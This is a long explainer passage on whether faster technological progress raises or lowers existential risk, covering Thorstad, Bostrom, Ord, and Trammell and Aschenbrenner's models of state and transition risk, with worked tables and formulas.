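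### A danger that people can change

Discounting takes the hazard rate, L, as given. According to a UK government policy paper on the Green Book rate, a high L means society should consume relatively more in the near term, because bad shocks may be coming. That is sensible advice for an official planning a bypass, who can't do anything about nuclear war, but odd advice for a whole society, which creates nearly all of the danger. A high L could equally be a reason for society to consume less and spend the savings on prevention.

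This is a problem for both sides. Cowen and any other progress advocate who relies on a high hazard rate must explain why people shouldn't try to lower it. At Stern's 0.1%, permanently cutting the hazard rate by a tenth would add 111 years to the expected future. Risk researchers often cite a high probability of catastrophe to show urgency, and then count the vast number of people who could live over millions of years. But most of those people will never exist if the probability stays high.

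In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this second problem to argue that high existential risk is a reason to doubt that reducing it is astronomically important. Many philosophers believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is this important, and they usually treat the first belief as support for the second.

### Thorstad's argument

The basic model comes from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as Harris explains in *Summary* (2023), a short account of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute. Time passes in centuries. Civilization faces the same risk r in each one, and a century is worth v if civilization survives it. The expected value of the future is

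V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this comes to 4v. Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, and the value of the future becomes

V′ = v(1 − r + fr)/r.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves fv. The gain doesn't depend on r, because a higher r means more danger to remove but also a shorter future to save. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the total from 4v to 4.5v, and halving it from 2% to 1% raises it from 49v to 49.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century's worth of value.

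Safety work can still be worthwhile on Thorstad's view, because a century of human life has great value. But cutting the risk by a trillionth gains only a trillionth of a century's value, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

So far a high risk is no worse than a low one, but it becomes a disadvantage if later centuries are worth more than this one, as progress advocates hope. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of this century's value. In the third column, value grows by the same amount each century, and in the last column it grows with the square of the number of centuries.

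| Risk per century | Every century worth the same | Steady growth | Growth with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth makes safety work much more valuable, but only where the risk is low enough for civilization to enjoy the growth. Lasting improvements in safety are also worth more when the risk is already low. Permanently halving the risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 9v if the risk starts at 20%, and from 49v to 99v if it starts at 2%.

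Reducing risk now is worth far more if the danger will soon pass. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and then drops to the upper bound for natural risk, so that survivors can expect another 8,700 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 174 centuries' worth of value, compared with 0.1 if the risk stays at 20%. The gain falls to 23 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to about 0.1 if it lasts fifty, because a civilization facing a 20% risk each century is very unlikely to survive that long.

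### Whether the danger will pass

A risk researcher who thinks the present danger is high therefore needs a reason to expect it to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree, and note that people have mostly asserted this "time of perils" hypothesis without defending it. Thorstad considers several defences and finds them weak.

Carl Sagan, Bostrom and Ord have all suggested that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that the danger will fall when wisdom catches up. If wisdom means governments acting for all of humanity, the stakes would become less than seven times larger for some countries, because they already contain 15% of the world's population. If it means patience, governments are unlikely to have much more of it than their voters. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but do little against engineered diseases or hostile AI. Thorstad has a higher opinion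 of the economic argument that richer societies will choose to buy more safety, though he criticized an early version of Aschenbrenner's model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model avoids the criticism.

On the EA Forum, a commenter called Larks complained in response to Harris's summary that Thorstad had put the most important argument in a footnote. Many people expect the danger to end because they expect advanced AI, if it goes well, to manage all the other risks. Thorstad had set this aside as too large a subject for one paper. Another commenter, titotal, defended the omission and doubted that any AI could keep every risk close to zero forever. If AI only halved a 20% risk permanently, the future would be worth 9v instead of 4v, which is good but not astronomical.

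Wei Dai then asked what could keep the risk as high as 10% per century forever. At some point civilization will have invented nearly everything that can be invented. It could then build defences against every known threat without worrying about surprises from new technology. Wei Dai put the chance that some threat has no affordable defence at perhaps 20%.

This is a better argument than the hope that AI will fix everything, because it requires only that technology eventually stops producing surprises. But it has gaps. Wei Dai's defences include surveillance, and a surveillance system strong enough to stop every threat for millions of years could become the kind of repressive world government that Bostrom counted as an existential disaster. Another commenter, who works on AI software, thought the danger from AI might recur every century for as long as machines are cleverer than the people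 trying to control them.

Risk researchers don't have to be sure that the time of perils hypothesis is true. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. In the example above, with one perilous century, a 10% chance that the danger will pass makes the gain from safety work worth about 17 centuries. The chance would have to be below about 0.5% for the gain to be worth less than one century, or below 4% if the perils last for ten centuries. Thorstad gives good reasons not to be confident in the hypothesis, but only much stronger reasons would push its probability that low.

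Even so, Thorstad's argument means that risk researchers can't show that safety should come first with an alarming estimate alone. The case for putting safety first gets stronger with every reason to think that survivors would be safe afterwards, which is why Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes Thorstad as recommending optimism.

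A risk that stays high also helps progress advocates, because it supports Cowen's short horizon without any pure time preference, which Ord argues cannot rescue the case for progress anyway. Thorstad lists this reduced need for controversial forms of discounting among the consequences of his argument in *High risk, low reward*. But a high hazard rate also shrinks the benefits of progress. An improvement that makes every future year 1% better is worth ten years of life at Stern's hazard rate, and only five and a half at Ord's higher one.

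The length of the future makes no difference to the choice between safety and an improvement that lasts as long as civilization does. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 82%, which makes the whole future 2.5% more valuable, however long it is. Making every century 2.5% better would do as much good. The time of perils hypothesis matters when the alternative to safety is a benefit that fades, such as relieving poverty this century. Progress can compete with safety even in a future of millions of years if it permanently raises the quality of life, but not if speeding it up only brings forward improvements that would have come anyway, as Daniel argued it does over very long periods.

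## The value of bringing all progress forward by a year

Daniel's point that timing matters little in a very long future goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003), which begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. Bostrom argues that the energy of distant stars goes to waste until a civilization can use it to support people. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and supposes that each could support ten billion people. That would allow 10^23 people to be alive at once, so each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10^13 potential lives. The loss is far larger if the people are computer simulations. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, which raises the loss to about 10^29 lives a second.

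If those lives are worth living, bringing technology forward by one second does more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed, because never settling the stars would be much worse than settling them late. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Suppose the settled future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally good. A delay of 10 million years then loses at most 1% of its value, while raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 1%. This is how Bostrom arrives at the exchange rate that Crawford's commenters argued about.

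This rate depends only on the length of the future, not on the number of people per star, because more people per star would increase the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four". He coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but many writers now use it for the loss from never expanding into space, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

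The exchange rate is very sensitive to pure time preference. At 1% a year, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% would justify a delay of only about two years. The rate also depends on the impersonal view, and Bostrom accepts that people with a person-affecting view have more reason to want speed.

### A year's head start

Bostrom considers safety far more important than speed but still counts speed as a benefit. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord (2024) asks whether speed is a benefit at all.

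Ord imagines a burst of progress that leaves civilization a year ahead in everything, including science, wealth, institutions and morals. People in 2050 would live as they would otherwise have lived in 2051, and so on for every later year. If life generally keeps improving, nearly every year would be better than it would otherwise have been. This standard argument for progress doesn't rely on impatience, because the advance would increase the total good as well as bring it sooner.

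But humanity will end one day, and the argument depends on what ends it. The end date may be *externally fixed*, for example by an asteroid or the death of the sun. Or it may be *progress-driven*, for example if some invention inevitably led to extinction soon after its discovery. Ord also puts nuclear war, exhausted resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy in this second group. If the end is progress-driven, bringing all progress forward by a year makes humanity end a year sooner.

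An example with a future of only five years shows the difference. Each number is the quality of life in one year, with today's quality set at 1.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 38 |
| A year ahead, earlier end date | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | – | 28 |

If the end date is fixed, bringing progress forward by a year swaps a year at today's quality for an extra year at the final quality, a gain of 9. If progress determines the end date, people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing for it. Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early song on an album that gets better as it goes on. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

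Write v₀ for the value of a year now, v_τ for the value of a year at the end, and p for the chance that the end date is externally fixed. On average, a one-year advance is worth

p(v_τ − v₀) − (1 − p)v₀ = p·v_τ − v₀,

which is positive when p is greater than v₀/v_τ. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, an advance is good on balance so long as the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. Ord uses these same figures in a footnote, as an illustration and not as an estimate, and calls this "a promising strategy for saving the expected value of progress".

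Someone who thinks humanity has a fair chance of surviving its own dangerous inventions and lasting until some natural event ends it could easily put p above the 10% threshold. So confidence that the time of perils will pass, which makes safety work so valuable, also supports a general advance. But the factor of ten is made up. If life at the end is only twice as good as now, the threshold rises to 50%. If civilization declines until its last years are worse than the present, an advance does harm even with a fixed end date.

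The example also assumes that the lead lasts until the end, and that the end date either stays fixed or moves by the full year, though it may depend partly on progress and partly on outside events. It considers when a catastrophe happens but ignores the possibility that acceleration changes the chance of one. It also leaves out endings other than extinction, such as a permanent global tyranny, which would matter in much the same way if progress brought it forward. Finally, adding up years in this way assumes that a future with less wellbeing is worse, which some views in population ethics deny.

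The same arithmetic applies to delay, with the signs reversed. Holding everything at today's level for a year lowers total value by 9 if the end date is fixed, and raises it by 1 if the end date is also delayed by a year.

### What Ord does not claim

Ord declines to say which kind of ending is more likely, and stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad. He calls himself a natural optimist and an advocate for progress. He argues that although historians have shown in detail how much progress has improved people's lives, their evidence can't show whether it has also brought forward the end. The benefits they describe are real in both versions of the example, which differ only in the last year.

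He also doesn't argue that stasis would be better. In the example, five years at today's quality would total 5, far less than the 28 that people get with faster progress and an earlier end. Stagnation would be better only if it made the future more than 28 years long. The argument for protecting progress from collapse therefore still holds, but it doesn't show that progress should be faster than it already is.

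Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because they usually model progress as continuing forever. If the future is endless, people in each year can have the improvements that would otherwise have come a year later, and nobody ever loses out, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

### Comparing speed with safety

The formula for the value of a one-year advance does not include the length of the future. A civilization that lasts a billion years gains no more from the advance than one that lasts a million, unless it also reaches a higher level of value. Ord's longer companion chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, uses this result to compare several ways of changing the future. Ord plots the value of human civilization at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future.

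Reducing existential risk is worth more the longer the future is, so advancing progress is worth little by comparison if the future is long. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, mostly at a high and steady level, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks reducing the risk by that much is far easier. Putting all of civilization a year ahead might take about a year's work by everyone alive, so even a very effective project would probably gain only days. For a civilization with only 1,000 years left, a year's advance would be worth a one-in-a-thousand improvement in the chance of survival, which helps to explain why Cowen's case for growth depends on a short horizon.

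Progress advocates usually want a higher growth rate, though, not just a single year's head start. Ord calls a permanent change of pace a *speed-up*, and its value does increase with the length of the future. The table applies Ord's formulas to a million-year future in which the average year is 8 times as good as the present and the last year 10 times as good. The values are in years at today's quality.

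| Change | If the end date is fixed | If the end date is progress-driven | Chance of a fixed end date needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything one year ahead | +9 | −1 | 10% |
| Everything 1% faster, permanently | +20,000 | −79,000 | 80% |
| Every year 1% better | +80,000 | +80,000 | None needed |

A permanent speed-up has much higher stakes than a head start, and a much higher threshold. If the end also comes sooner, a head start loses one year at today's modest quality, while a permanent speed-up shortens every period, including the best ones. For the speed-up to be worthwhile, the chance that the end date is fixed must generally exceed the average quality divided by the final quality. If civilization spends nearly all its time on a high plateau, that fraction is close to 1. The 10% threshold for a head start therefore does little to support making progress permanently faster.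 A speed-up that lasts only until people have invented nearly everything is less dangerous, because from then on it amounts to a large head start.

Ord also doubts that people can cause many true speed-ups. Farming greatly sped up change, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably just made it happen earlier. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a true speed-up because people invented it only once. The same doubt applies to the last row of the table, since many improvements that seem permanent would have come later anyway.

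A head start could compete with safety in one kind of future, where value grows exponentially right up to the end. Being a year ahead would then make every later year better by the same percentage. In a 2025 comment summarizing the published chapter on its book's *Summary thread*, Ord considers such growth unlikely over very long periods, for reasons much like Karnofsky's and Daniel's.

### Replies

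One reply is that Ord gives the distant future too much weight. With a high enough rate of pure time preference, an advance can be worthwhile even if it brings the end closer. At a rate of 10% a year, the five-year future with no change is worth 22.3, while the one that runs a year ahead and ends early is worth 23.4, even though it contains less value before discounting.

Ord accepts the arithmetic but thinks it leaves progress advocates with a poor argument. They would have to say that progress is good only because society cares little about the people who live at the end, which Ord describes as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". That is a strange position for a movement that says progress benefits future generations. Cowen couldn't adopt it without giving up his second premise, and Ord reports in *Robust longterm comparisons* that philosophers almost uniformly reject pure time preference.

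Discounting for the chance of extinction doesn't avoid the problem either. A constant hazard rate like Stern's implies that the pace of progress doesn't affect humanity's chance of reaching any given date. Anyone who uses it to value faster progress therefore assumes an externally fixed end.

Other critics doubt that anyone can know such things. Crawford told Collier that people in progress studies often respond to longtermism by saying that nobody has any idea what the long-term future holds, let alone how to control it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a similar objection to Bostrom. It argues that because experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, claims about what any policy will do over billions of years deserve little credence.

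This is a good reason to distrust calculations like Bostrom's, but it is less damaging to Ord, who claims not to know whether an advance is good. A better reply is that the lead may not last. Suppose being a year ahead makes a difference for two centuries and then fades, by which time life is three times as good as today. If the end comes later than that, the advance doesn't change its date. People have swapped a year at today's quality for one at three times that quality, so they gain the equivalent of two years at today's quality, whichever kind of ending awaits them. Ord's chapter includes a formula for temporary advances. A progress advocate who used it would escape most of Ord's objection, but would have to give up the claim that faster progress today benefits people forever.

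In *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a blogger called Noah accepts Ord's framework and argues that people should act on the assumption that humanity's end date is fixed. A civilization that destroys itself probably never spread far from Earth and probably governed itself badly, so its future would have been worth less. Most of the value is in futures where humanity survives until something outside its control ends it, and faster progress helps in those futures.

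Part of this argument works. The potential gain from an advance depends on how good the final years are, and a civilization spread across many worlds might reach a far higher level than ours. The potential loss is never more than one year at today's quality. But Noah also counts the greater length of these futures in their favour, and length adds nothing to the value of a one-year advance. Noah also concedes that an end whose timing depends on progress might be 15 times as likely as an end at a fixed date. If so, the final years would have to be more than 16 times as good as the present for an advance to be worthwhile.

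The sign of the result can also flip if a year at today's quality is bad overall, because losing that year would then be good. Someone who thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives should be glad to skip such a year, provided that progress will eventually end factory farming.

Finally, progress might make the future longer. Richer societies could learn to deflect asteroids, for example. Ord would welcome such an argument but thinks the asteroid example fails, because natural dangers are such a small part of the total risk. He is also unpersuaded by the claim, which Cowen also makes, that growth keeps societies stable. Like Wiblin, he thinks this claim supports speeding up progress only where growth is slow. Even then, he adds, growth might shorten the future, and people would be pursuing it only to avoid collapse.

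## Whether speed shortens or adds to danger

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have another reason to think that speed could lengthen the future. Some levels of technology are more dangerous than others, and a civilization that moves through the dangerous ones quickly has less time to destroy itself. Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote the first draft of the argument in 2019.

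### Adding up danger by level of technology

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. "Technology" is meant broadly, so one level might include both the ability to engineer a virus and the ability to make a vaccine against it. Write h(A) for the hazard rate at level A, and Ȧ for the pace of progress, meaning the number of levels gained per year. Civilization then spends 1/Ȧ years at each level, so cumulative risk is the same whether we add it up over years or over levels:

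X = ∫ h dt = ∫ h(A) · (1/Ȧ) dA

Moving faster through any stage reduces the danger that stage adds. Suppose civilization must pass through three dangerous stages before it reaches safety, and each would take 50 years at the present pace.

| Stage | Hazard rate per year | Risk added at present pace | Risk added at double pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
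| 3 | 0.2% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative risk | | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| Chance of survival | | 70% | 84% |

Doubling the pace improves the overall chance of survival but raises the chance of catastrophe over the next 50 years from 5% to 12%, because people reach the second stage after 25 years instead of 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in their slides that someone who cares mainly about the near term can therefore have good reason to slow technology down, even when someone who cares about the long term should speed it up. This reverses the usual positions of the two movements.

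At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, skipping one year of risk raises the chance of survival by about one part in a thousand. By comparison, Ord valued a year's head start in a million-year future at about one part in a million. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, most of the long-run value of speed comes from greater safety, and very little from reaching richer years sooner.

The lead has to last to make civilization safer, though. If a burst of progress later fades, civilization in effect skips a year now and repeats one later. If the hazard rate is 0.1% today and 0.2% when the lead disappears, the repeated year is more dangerous than the skipped one, so the chance of survival is slightly lower than it would have been without the burst. A progress advocate who answers Ord by saying that a head start is only temporary can't also assume that it makes civilization safer.

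The argument also requires the hazard rate to eventually fall towards zero, fast enough that cumulative risk is finite. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at the present pace, and a permanent acceleration can sometimes change that but a temporary one can't. Suppose the hazard rate is 10% a year divided by the technology level. If technology grows as 1 + t, where t is the number of years from now, cumulative risk is infinite. If it grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk is only 0.1, and the chance of survival is about 90%.

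So in this model faster progress either lowers cumulative risk or leaves it infinite. But the model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up would rest on the "blind hope" that the trend reverses. They look for a better reason in rich societies' greater willingness to pay for safety.

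### The trouble with standing still

If technology stops advancing while the hazard rate is above zero, the rate stays at that level and catastrophe is certain eventually. Going back to an earlier state of technology would not prevent this either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again, and if the world were sent back enough times, they would presumably fail to survive.

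*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on a forum for progress advocates, is named for the mistaken assumption that if technology stays the same, society will too. It credits the idea to Lewis Anslow, whose example is the movement against nuclear power. Demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more coal. The post argues similarly that existing AI systems would go on spreading disinformation and automating jobs even if nobody built better ones.

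These are good objections to the view that a halt has no costs. They don't show that a halt is more dangerous than continuing, and the post doesn't claim that they do. It describes the choice as a tradeoff between two sets of risks and says the answer could still be to "shut it all down".

Calling catastrophe "certain" also leaves out how soon it is likely to happen. Civilization has an even chance of lasting about 700 years at a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and about 700,000 years at a rate of one in a million. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both cases, but most people would consider lasting 700,000 years a great success.

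Aschenbrenner shared his first draft in a 2019 EA Forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, under the username leopold. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, raised this problem in the comments, asking whether the expected number of lives mattered more than the chance of surviving indefinitely, since a civilization might last tens of millions of years even if it was bound to end. Aschenbrenner replied that a world doomed to eventual catastrophe seems worth far less than one where people last for ages, but he wanted to think more about the intermediate cases. The 2024 draft concedes that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy if the hazard rate never falls to zero, because stagnating at a low enough level of technology could keep people safe for a very long time.

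How long people could safely stop research today depends on how much of the danger comes from things that already exist. Another commenter, riceissa, started from Ord's estimate that human-caused dangers have about a 19% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Riceissa then left out unaligned AI and unforeseen technologies and reduced the figure for engineered pandemics, which lowered the estimate to between 0.3% and 4%. Trammell replied that Ord's 19% comes mostly from things people may invent later this century. If the present risk is about 1% per century, and most of that comes from nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate, stopping research might reduce it only to 0.8%.

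Both could be right. Stopping would do little to reduce today's danger but would prevent the much larger increase that Ord expects. At 0.8% per century, civilization would last 12,500 years on average, far longer than Cowen expects it to last anyway.

This is why a very high peak of danger ahead can be an argument for not crossing at all. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, who had AI in mind, argued that if we are still at the foot of a tall mountain of risk, it might be better to stay there. Under state risk, though, a higher peak makes a quick crossing more valuable, so the mountain's height is not an argument for crossing it slowly.

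Suppose that stopping leaves a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which gives 1,000 expected years, while crossing the peak adds 3 to cumulative risk, which leaves a 5% chance of survival. If the survivors can expect another million years, crossing gives 50,000 expected years and is the better gamble. If they can expect only 10,000, crossing gives 500, and stopping is better. The commenter preferred to lower the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety, without slowing growth.

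### When safety runs on its own clock

The calculations so far speed up everything that affects the hazard rate by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong when some things speed up and others don't. The hazard rate is a danger index multiplied by a safety factor. The danger index grows as (1 + t)^k because technology gets riskier, while better policies and tools shrink the safety factor as 1/(1 + t)² on a fixed calendar. The hazard rate is therefore (1 + t)^(k−2), and cumulative risk is

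X = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k) if k < 1, and infinite if k ≥ 1.

With k = 0.5, cumulative risk is 2. The table compares three ways of going faster from there.

| What speeds up | Hazard rate | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + t)^(−1.5) | 2 | 13.5% |
| Everything, to twice the pace | (1 + 2t)^(−1.5) | 1 | 37% |
| Risky technology only, to twice the pace | (1 + 2t)^0.5/(1 + t)² | 2.57 | 7.6% |
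| Risky technology only, with k raised to 1.5 | (1 + t)^(−0.5) | Infinite | 0 |

The last row is extreme because the dangerous technology's lead over the safety measures grows forever. But just doubling that technology's pace cuts the chance of survival almost in half, whereas doubling the pace of everything nearly triples that chance.

There are reasons to expect the unbalanced kind of acceleration. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, argues in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that modern economies may be systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than safeguards. In the 2019 discussion, riceissa mentioned the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the work of building an unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of building a safe one. If so, a richer world that can hire more researchers would speed up dangerous work more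 than protective work.

Several recent models of AI development assume that safety knowledge takes time to develop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Slowing down adds state risk, because the lab spends more months with each dangerous model, and does not directly reduce the risk of moving to the next one. But the lab can use the extra time for safety research. If it first puts all its computing power into safety, then follows the original development path with a smaller share of its growing supply, the risk falls to 8%.

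In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the danger from every later AI model by 64%. If the cumulative risk is 1.39, that cut would raise the chance of survival from 25% to 61%, not counting the danger during the extra year. The large benefits in both models depend on how productive safety research is, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* shows that slowing AI could increase or reduce danger, depending on that productivity and on how dangerous each level of capability is.

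These models weaken a popular argument based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. *AI acceleration*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of 20 means less exposure to danger, and concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". This works only if the safety research can also be done in a quarter of the time and the danger comes from the years between steps rather than from the steps themselves.

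Competition between countries can also keep a richer world from doing enough for safety. In a 2019 draft, Aschenbrenner warned that even a short period of stagnation could greatly reduce humanity's prospects, using a model in which society chooses how much to spend on safety. The researcher Carl Shulman objected that the model treated this as a choice the whole world makes together, "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Shulman argued that a world that made decisions together would have no nuclear arsenals and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop COVID-19. But each country bears only part of the harm from a global catastrophe, and however rich it is, it may build dangerous weapons because it fears being conquered.

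The simple model assumes nothing about how people choose safety policies, so Shulman's criticism doesn't apply to it. But the criticism weakens the main reason for expecting the hazard rate to fall, and without such a fall the simple model rules out lasting survival.

A high level of state risk may not discourage the competitors. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) analyses firms that remain exposed to danger after they stop advancing. By stopping, such a firm avoids only the extra danger it would have created by going further, so a severe but constant hazard does nothing to stop the race. Raising the danger equally at every technology level prolongs the race, because firms that already expect a short future have less to lose.

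### Danger from the act of invention

The discussion so far has mainly covered the danger of having a technology. Speed has a different effect on transition risk, which is the danger of developing or first using one.

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or a mixture of good and bad, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing their misuse.

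*Securing Posterity*, Aschenbrenner's article in Works in Progress, illustrates the urn analogy with the first nuclear test. Some physicists had worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. If they had been wrong, running the test in 1955 instead of 1945 would have made no difference.

Riceissa suggested an analogy with walking or running through rain. State risk is like ordinary rain, in which running keeps you drier because fewer drops fall on you before you reach shelter. Transition risk is like rain whose drops hang motionless in the air, so that you would hit the same number at any speed.

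In Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technological development, each proportional improvement in technology carries the same chance of catastrophe, however long it takes. If every doubling carries a 1% chance, a civilization has about a 90% chance of surviving ten doublings, whether they take 50 years or 5,000. Slowing down only postpones the risk from later doublings, so the civilization can improve its chances only by stopping before the tenth.

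Jones's assumption is a special case, because running many experiments at once might be more or less dangerous than running them one after another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), on the pace of progress. Leaving out safety policy, the hazard rate is

h = c · A^α · Ȧ^ζ,

where c sets the overall level of danger and α determines whether more advanced experiments are riskier. Since each technology level lasts 1/Ȧ years, its contribution to cumulative risk is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the number of years. The table starts from a cumulative risk of 0.2, or an 82% chance of survival.

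| ζ | Yearly hazard at double pace | Cumulative risk at double pace | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.14 | 87% |
| 1 (Russian roulette) | 2 times | 0.20 | 82% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 0.28 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 times | 0.40 | 67% |

The exponent ζ could be above 1 if people normally learn from one experiment before they start the next, or if several accidents at once would overwhelm the people responding to them. It could be below 1 if inventions that arrive together help protect against one another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't estimate ζ, which probably varies between fields. A risk researcher who wants to slow a technology because its development is dangerous should have some reason to think that ζ is above 1 in that field, or that people working on safety will use the extra time well.

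### The least dangerous pace

The real world has both kinds of risk. If ζ is above 1, going faster reduces state risk but increases transition risk, so some pace minimizes total danger. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that this pace is always above zero if there is any state risk, though it need not be as fast as possible (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). In the abstract, they add that it "may easily be high".

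The case ζ = 2 is easy to work out. Let S and T be the total state risk and transition risk at the present pace. At g times that pace, cumulative risk is

X = S/g + T·g,

which is lowest when g = √(S/T). As g approaches zero, the first term grows without limit, which is why standing still forever is never the safest choice when there is any state risk.

The least dangerous pace may still be slower than the present one. In the example of the civilization that needs 100 years to reach safety, S was 0.20 and T was 0.10. The least dangerous pace there is 1.4 times the present one, though speeding up to it raises the chance of survival only from 74% to 75%. If state risk is a tenth as large, the least dangerous pace is less than half the present one, and slowing to it raises the chance of survival from 89% to 91%.

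Showing that the best growth rate is positive doesn't show that growth should be faster. The 2025 abstract says there is no tradeoff between consumption and safety below the risk-minimizing rate, which leaves open the possibility of one above it. The December 2024 draft put more emphasis on speed and called the tradeoff "typically illusory", though it also described the effect of speed on transition risk as ambiguous.

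### Whether the end comes, and when

Ord argues that if progress determines when humanity ends, a year's head start brings the end a year closer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a balanced acceleration can't raise cumulative state risk. The two claims are compatible, because Ord's is about when a catastrophe happens and theirs is about whether it ever does. If catastrophe is inevitable at some level of technology, reaching that level a year sooner leaves its probability at 100%, but humanity loses a year.

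A single formula can include both effects. Let V be the expected value of the whole future, measured in years at today's quality, and suppose that the hazard rate and any end date depend only on how far technology has advanced. Jumping ahead by one year avoids this year's chance h of losing everything, but also gives up the year itself. The net gain is approximately

h·V − 1.

At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the jump is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present one. If the future is worth a million such years, the jump gains about 999 of them. If every year is equally good and civilization can expect only another 700 years, which is close to Cowen's guess, the jump loses 0.3 of a year.

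With pure transition risk and ζ = 1, skipping a year avoids no danger, because people still have to make every dangerous invention. The h·V term disappears and the result is −1, the same loss Ord calculated for a progress-driven end.

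## Safety as a product of wealth and technology

Hurrying through dangerous levels of technology makes sense only if safer levels lie beyond them. Progress advocates think they do, because they regard safety as a product of progress. Crawford counts safety as one dimension of progress, like speed, cost and power. Inventors developed the air brake for trains and the fire sprinkler mainly to save lives. Other inventions made life safer as a side effect, such as the electric light bulb, which was brighter than the gas lamp and less likely to start a fire. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, Crawford accepts that progress also brings risks, from pollution to rogue AI. He recommends "solutionism", by which he means admitting such problems and working to solve them.

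The physicist David Deutsch defends a more general version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable, but that people can solve any problem the laws of physics allow them to solve if they acquire the right knowledge. A society that stops learning will eventually meet a danger it doesn't know how to handle.

If safety counts as progress, then more of that kind of progress makes people safer by definition, and no risk researcher would object. The two movements disagree about whether growing wealth and technological power make people safer.

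### A century of accidents at work

American workplaces are a good test because their accident records go back more than a century and industry created many of the dangers. The steel figures below come from *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a case study on Crawford's blog, The Roots of Progress. The other figures come from safety historian Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

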